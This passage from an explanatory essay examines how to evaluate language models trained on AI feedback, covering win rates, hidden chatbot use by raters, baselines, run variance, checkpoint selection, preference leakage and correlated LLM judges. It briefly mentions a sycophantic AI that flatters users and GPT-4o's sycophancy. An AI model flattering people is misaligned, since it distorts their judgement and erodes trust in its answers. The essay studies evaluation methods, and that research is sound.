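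Showing less information also has a drawback. When the assistant's verdict was correct, raters who saw it with the evidence and reasoning were right 86% of the time and were less likely than other groups to reject good advice. Seeing all three best helped people accept correct verdicts, but it also made them accept wrong ones. Giving raters the sources without a verdict might reduce this problem, but they would need more time to read them.

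The choice of AI assistant for raters also matters in a test of AI feedback. If the assistant is the model that supplied the training labels, or a close relative, it may miss the same errors the labeller did. Raters who trusted it would then bring the labeller's preferences into a test that was supposed to be independent of them. Using an unrelated model would reduce this risk, but models from different companies can still make similar mistakes.

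### Raters who secretly use language models

Some raters may use AI without telling the researchers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen responses they believed came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at recognising such responses. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

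These figures count researchers who noticed the problem, so they don't show how many crowdworkers use language models. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models when producing text. In the newest figure they cite, from 2025, 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Both figures are about writing. Raters in a pairwise comparison only have to click, so they have less reason to ask a model for help, but comparing two long reports is tedious and a model can do it in seconds.

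Even if only a minority of raters copy their votes from a chatbot, they could create a false gain. Suppose raters have no preference of their own between a model trained on AI feedback and its baseline, but a popular chatbot picks the trained model 80% of the time. If 30% of raters copied the chatbot's choice, the trained model would win 59% of the votes. The copied votes would also tend to match one another, so agreement between raters would rise and the data would look more reliable.

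Researchers would find it hard to detect raters who use a chatbot to vote. Many of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use recognised it from the writing style, but a vote contains no writing. Unusually fast responses were an equally common clue, but a rater could wait before clicking. Attention checks are little help because a language model can pass many of them. Researchers can disable copying and pasting or show the text as an image, but this only makes cheating less convenient. Asking raters to explain their choices would provide some clues from writing style, but it also gives them another reason to use a chatbot. For an important comparison, it may be safer to have a smaller group vote under supervision, even though the win rate would have a wider margin of error.

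### When preference is the standard

For some qualities, there may be no right answer beyond what users prefer. If most people find A's tone more pleasant than B's, a panel of experts can't show that B's is really more pleasant. The same is true of much humour, style and visual design. Experts may even be worse judges of these qualities than ordinary users, since the product isn't for them. On this view, a preference test measures tone directly rather than standing in for some better measure, because the developer wants to know what users prefer.

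There is a good case for using preference tests on matters of taste, though it applies to each user separately. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. If 60% of users prefer a chatty assistant, the other 40% are not wrong to want a terse one.

The defence fails when a preference depends on a false belief. Researchers can test for this by telling raters about a fault they missed and asking whether they still prefer the same answer. A rater who chose A's reply about leftover rice would almost certainly switch after learning that the advice was dangerous, but one who chose A because it was friendly would have no reason to switch after learning which company made it.

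Votes are only a partial test of clarity, because readers know whether an explanation felt easy to follow but can be wrong about whether they understood it. Votes are enough for a developer who only wants the text to be pleasant to read. If the goal is for readers to learn something, the developer should also ask them a few questions afterwards.

The tone of an emotional conversation can be hard for an outsider to judge. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers sometimes disagreed about whether a reply dismissed a person's feelings or showed understanding. Experts judging the same conversations never disagreed this way, and the researchers think the crowdworkers had missed nuances or paid too little attention to context. The person receiving the reply may feel differently from both groups, so the experts aren't automatically right.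 But the crowdworkers' disagreement suggests that a bystander's quick vote is a poor substitute for that person's own view.

Preferences can also change with experience. The people who chose the sycophantic AI after trying all three had good evidence about which one they enjoyed, but they could not have learned from a few short conversations how months of flattery would affect their judgement or their relationships. Some might change their minds if they knew, and researchers could find out how many with a longer study. Others might understand the effects and still want the flattering AI. Collecting more votes would not settle whether a developer should then provide it, because that is a question about values.

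## Whether the gain came from the AI feedback

Suppose the kitchen company has shown that people prefer model A and that its answers really are better. In the original example, A had also trained on a thousand recipes by chefs, which model B never saw, so the company still can't tell whether the AI feedback caused the improvement. A win rate compares two finished models, and any difference in how the company trained them could explain the result.

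### Choosing the comparison model

What a win shows depends on the rival.

| Rival | What a win suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | The extra stage of training helped | More prompts, more computing, longer answers |
| RLHF model | AI labels worked better than human labels | More labels, or instructions closer to the raters' |
| Model that imitates a stronger model's answers | Judgements taught something that copying did not | Unequal numbers of prompts, a weak choice of teacher |
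| Model with the same prompts and computing budget but no AI feedback | The judgements themselves helped | Luck in training |

Most studies compare against the supervised baseline because they have to train it anyway. Lee and colleagues' 71% win rate on summaries comes from such a comparison, so it measures the effect of the whole extra stage of training, not the AI feedback alone. The before-and-after comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* has the same limit.

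A win over an RLHF model doesn't show that either model improved on the baseline. Researchers also have to decide whether to give both methods the same budget or the same number of labels, since one human label costs about as much as 11 AI labels at Lee and colleagues' prices. A company choosing how to spend its money should use equal budgets, while a researcher asking whether AI judgements are as informative as human ones should use equal numbers of labels.

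To test the last rival explanation in the table, researchers could continue supervised training on the prompts used for the RLAIF model's feedback. A stricter control keeps the whole training procedure but shuffles the labels at random, which removes only the content of the judgements. Another useful control is to always label the longer answer as better. If the resulting model wins as often as the RLAIF model, the RLAIF model may have learned little from the AI labeller except to write longer answers.

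### Imitating the judge instead

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* whether a model learns more from a strong model's judgements or from its answers. (This is a different group from the Sharma and colleagues who studied sycophancy.) They had noticed that many openly released models were first trained to imitate answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then trained on the judgements of GPT-4, a stronger model, so the second stage introduced both a better source and a new kind of training.

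The researchers took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They trained several base models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, in up to four ways:

- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's feedback on the other 90%
- imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts
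- imitating GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learning from GPT-4's feedback on the other 90%

The feedback stage mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. GPT-4 then judged each finished model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts against those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

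When models were first trained on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 raised their win rate, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But training on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts instead worked as well or better for every base model. When models were trained on GPT-4's answers from the start, its feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

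In their abstract, they attribute the gains from feedback "virtually entirely" to the weaker teacher, but elsewhere they write "partly". Either way, the feedback probably did cause a gain, because the first two models in the list trained on the same prompts and the one that received GPT-4's feedback did better. If the model would have learned more from responses written by GPT-4, the feedback still helped, but it was not the best use of GPT-4.

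The experiment does show that the size of a gain depends on how good the baseline is. A researcher who starts with a weak baseline and adds feedback from a much stronger model may measure a large gain that would disappear if the baseline were trained on better examples. Lee and colleagues trained their baseline to imitate summaries written by people and did not compare it with a model trained to imitate the large labelling model's summaries. Their 71% could therefore come partly from access to a more capable model. The 68% they got with a labeller the same size as the trained model is harder to explain this way.

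### Why copying can beat feedback

Sharma, Keh and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers, while another learns from perfectly ranked preferences over 500,000 pairs of its own answers. The second copy improves but remains well below the first, because its pairs contain almost no answers as good as the teacher's. The researchers expect feedback to do better when the student's answers sometimes surpass the teacher's.

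That condition matters for the most capable models, which have no stronger model to imitate. The experiments used fairly small models that had stronger models to imitate, so they are weak evidence about what feedback can do for a developer's best model.

People find comparing answers easier than writing them, but comparing can take a language model more compute than writing, because it has to process both answers first. The usual economic argument for collecting preferences from people therefore doesn't automatically apply to AI feedback.

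The gain from feedback also varied with the base model. The researchers swapped the preference data of two models of similar size, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Llama won 45.0% of comparisons after training on its own data and 47.6% after training on Mistral's. Mistral won 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's. Changing the data changed the win rate by 2.6 points, while changing the base model changed it by 23.5.

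The training algorithm mattered too. With Mistral, DPO raised the win rate by 14.4 points over the supervised model, and imitating GPT-4 raised it by about 20. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores newly written answers with a reward model, raised it by at most 3.4 points. The researchers suspect that PPO did worse because their computing budget was limited. A small gain can therefore mean that the training went badly, even if the feedback was good.

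### One run per method

Reinforcement learning involves chance. The model samples its own answers and usually sees the prompts in random order, so running the same procedure twice produces two somewhat different models. Raters can only compare the models that came out. If the claim is about the method and not just one model, the number of training runs matters as well as the number of votes:

variance of the win rate = run variance / number of runs + variance of one vote / number of votes

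The run variance measures how much the true win rate would differ from run to run. In an invented case, suppose its standard deviation is 3 percentage points and the rival model stays fixed. With independent votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard errors are:

| Training runs | Total votes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |

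Collecting 9,000 extra votes helps much less here than training four more models. But training is expensive, and many studies report only one model per method. In their paper's checklist, Sharma, Keh and colleagues say that the cost of repeatedly collecting teacher data limited their error bars. The standard errors they report for the swapped preference data, about 1.6 to 1.8 points, are what 805 prompts would produce for a single trained model.

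Variation between training runs could easily explain a win rate of 52%, but probably not one of 71%. Huang, Liao and colleagues gave their two constitutional models the same random seeds, which removes some chance differences, but they compared only one pair of models, and different seeds might have produced a different gap. A company that only wants to know whether to release the model it has already trained can ignore this variation.

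### Choosing which version to test

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They often use an LLM judge to choose one, since paying people to compare every checkpoint would be slow and expensive. If they report the same scores they used to make the choice, the chosen checkpoint's score will tend to be too high, as it does when companies submit many versions of a model to Chatbot Arena.

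Sharma, Keh and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each method. They chose the PPO checkpoint by its reward-model score on held-out prompts, but they do not say in their appendix which measure they used for imitation or DPO. For imitation, they tried three learning rates and evaluated each at three points, giving nine candidates, compared with three for DPO. If all the candidates were equally good and the researchers chose by AlpacaEval win rate, luck could raise the best score by as much as about 2.6 points with nine candidates and 1.5 with three. The true effect would be smaller because every candidate answered the same prompts. An extra advantage of about a point for imitation would not explain its lead of almost 6 points over DPO with Mistral, but it could change which method scores higher when the results are closer.

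Asking people to judge the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this inflation, but the AI judge has still chosen which checkpoint they see. If the judge favors long, confident answers, it may pick a late checkpoint that people like less than an earlier one, and a human test would then understate what the feedback could have achieved. If the same judge also picks the baseline's checkpoint, AI judgements have shaped both models, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of those judgements.

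To avoid this, researchers can fix the stopping point in advance, or choose checkpoints using a small set of human votes on prompts left out of the final test. They should also give each method the same number of attempts.

### Judges that favour their own students

Using GPT-4 both to give feedback and to judge the final models seems to favour models trained on that feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues used the same instructions for both, so these models were trained on the same criteria used to evaluate them. Models trained to imitate GPT-4 still matched or beat them, which makes the result more impressive. But imitation also teaches a model to write like GPT-4, and GPT-4 may rate that style more highly.

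Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this kind of favouritism. They had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another. The researchers compared how often a judge chose its own student with how often another judge chose that student:

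excess for one student = (own judge's win rate − average of both judges' win rates) / average of both judges' win rates

The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students in a pair. For students built on Mistral 7B, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good and the judges equally biased, that score would mean each judge chose its own student about 62% of the time.

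The score fell to 5.2%, or about 53% in the same simple case, when the students learned from the judges' preferences through DPO instead of copying their answers. This suggests that an AI judge favours a model trained on its feedback, but much less than it favours one that imitates its writing.

If GPT-4 had a similar bias in the earlier experiments, that bias accounted for some of imitation's lead over feedback. The size of the effect is unknown, because the bias was measured with different models and judges. The finding that GPT-4's feedback added nothing after imitation is also uncertain. Li and colleagues found that judges favoured a model more when a larger share of its training examples came from the judge. The feedback-trained model had imitated GPT-4 on 10% of the prompts and its rival on all of them, so GPT-4 may have rated the rival too highly. A blinded human comparison of the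 same models would help settle both questions.

Judges related to the models that wrote the training answers can be biased too. The leakage score was 8.9% when the judges came from the same series as those models, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the judges were older models from the same companies.

The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. This could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both favoured the same style. The score measures only differences between judges, so it would not detect a preference they shared.

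The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' writing. They did no better than guessing when asked to identify it, although a small classifier trained on the three students' answers identified the author 82.4% of the time. Style explained part of the bias. In one test, rewriting the answers to remove differences in style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Hiding the models' names is therefore not enough to prevent the bias, since a judge may respond to a model's style without knowing which model wrote the text.

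Li and colleagues also checked GPT-4 against human verdicts on pairs that included an answer from a related model, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people had preferred the other one more often than it made the opposite mistake, a gap of 17.8 percentage points. Asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing reduced the gap only to 15.6 points. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, so researchers can reduce the bias if they measure it first.

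### A gain that people did not see

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested AI feedback with both human and LLM judges. They began with a supervised baseline built on a small Llama model, then trained copies of it on preferences from different sources. Crowdworkers compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003:

| Further training | Human win rate |
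|---|---|
| PPO on human feedback | 55% |
| PPO on GPT-4's feedback | 50% |
| None (supervised baseline) | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated feedback | 43% |

The noisy feedback came from 13 simulated raters, all OpenAI models given varied instructions. The researchers randomly reversed a quarter of their choices to imitate human inconsistency. When the same simulated raters judged the results without the added noise, PPO trained in simulation won 46.8% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 and the baseline won 36.7%. This 10-point gain did not appear when people judged the results.

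The margin of error on the human difference is about 5 points, so people may have missed a small gain, but chance in the votes is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The noise may have made the training less effective, but that wouldn't explain why the judges liked the result and people didn't. The model may well have learned something the simulated raters valued more than people do.

GPT-4's feedback, without the added noise, produced a gain that people noticed. The 6-point gain over the baseline is statistically significant if the votes are the only source of chance, but it comes from comparing individual trained models. More supervised training alone did not produce a gain. A model that had imitated 52,000 examples won 40.7% of human comparisons, slightly less than the baseline, which had imitated 10,000.

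The model trained on human feedback (RLHF) did better still, but the evaluators were not neutral. The researchers drew them from the same small group of crowdworkers as the labellers, so the RLHF model was trained on the preferences of the group that later judged it. Evaluators who had supplied no training labels would have made the test fairer.

*AlpacaFarm* is better known for a more favourable result. Its rankings of systems in simulation and with people had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 for the six models the researchers had trained themselves. Only one neighbouring pair of those six changed places. This is good evidence that simulation can help researchers choose a training method before they pay for human labels.

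The correlation is weaker evidence of whether LLM judges fairly evaluate models trained on AI feedback. For the methods that learn from preferences, the researchers compared models trained on simulated feedback and scored by simulated judges with models trained on human feedback and scored by people. The feedback and the judge changed together, so a judge's bias towards models trained on simulated feedback could raise all their scores without changing their order. The human win rates in the table reveal such a bias because people judged all four models.

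The best point to stop training can also depend on the judge. With human feedback and human judges, win rates rose and then fell as the models optimised harder for the reward model. When GPT-4 gave the feedback and judged the results, the researchers saw no fall. They suspect this is partly because people chose less consistently than GPT-4, which led to a worse reward model. But people did not judge the models trained on GPT-4's feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have kept preferring the later ones.

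### Nine judges, about two votes

One remedy is to use several judges from different companies, in the hope that their biases cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label.

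Kohli then measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated and calculated the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. On a separate set of 1,000 pairwise preferences, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Adding more judges with a correlation of 0.391 could never raise the total above 2.6.

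Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem either. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest. When all nine judges agreed on an item in the main task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare.

By the same formula, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence datasets, so human errors also overlapped, but less. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them chose. The estimate also ignores lasting differences between annotators.

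Kohli studied classification and choices with an agreed answer, so the correlation may differ for open-ended writing. The result is still a reason to doubt a unanimous panel of AI judges. If the judges share the labeller's taste for a certain style, adding more of them will make the panel look more certain without making it more independent. People share some of these tastes, but their votes at least come from outside the group of models that supplied the feedback.

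### When a model can stand in for people

Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers want to know when an LLM judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the model with at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 examples. The test checks whether the model's labels are as good as those of a randomly chosen annotator, for instance by being as close to what the rest of the group chose. This standard is more useful than perfect agreement because people don't agree perfectly either.

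On nine of ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting technique passed. But the researchers tried six models and four prompting techniques, so this is not the pass rate for a typical judge. A team that tries many combinations on the same examples and keeps the best should retest it on new examples.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to studies where different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a group of human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a set margin. Models passed about half of the tests on real data. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task, so a judge that is adequate for one kind of question may fail on another.

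Agreement with people on ordinary answers is not enough to validate a judge that is related to the source of the AI feedback. Suppose people split evenly over 100 pairs of answers from model A and its baseline, and the judge disagrees with them on 20. A's win rate under the judge is still 50% if half of those disagreements favour A, but it rises to 70% if all 20 do. Agreement is 80% in both cases, so researchers have to check which model the judge's errors favour, using answers from the two models they want to compare.

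Evaluators could collect human votes on a random sample of pairs and use them to correct the win rate an AI judge reports on a much larger set. This removes the judge's average bias, but it may reduce the number of human votes needed by less than expected. When both models win about half the time, a judge that agrees with individual human votes 70% of the time can reduce that number by only about 16%, even with unlimited machine verdicts and the best statistical weighting. At 85% agreement, the reduction is about half. Since two people often agree on only about 70% of pairs, a judge will rarely reach 85% on close comparisons.

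Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction of this kind can reduce the amount of trusted data needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. A developer testing its most capable model has no stronger judge, so it would still need at least half as many human votes as it would without the judge.
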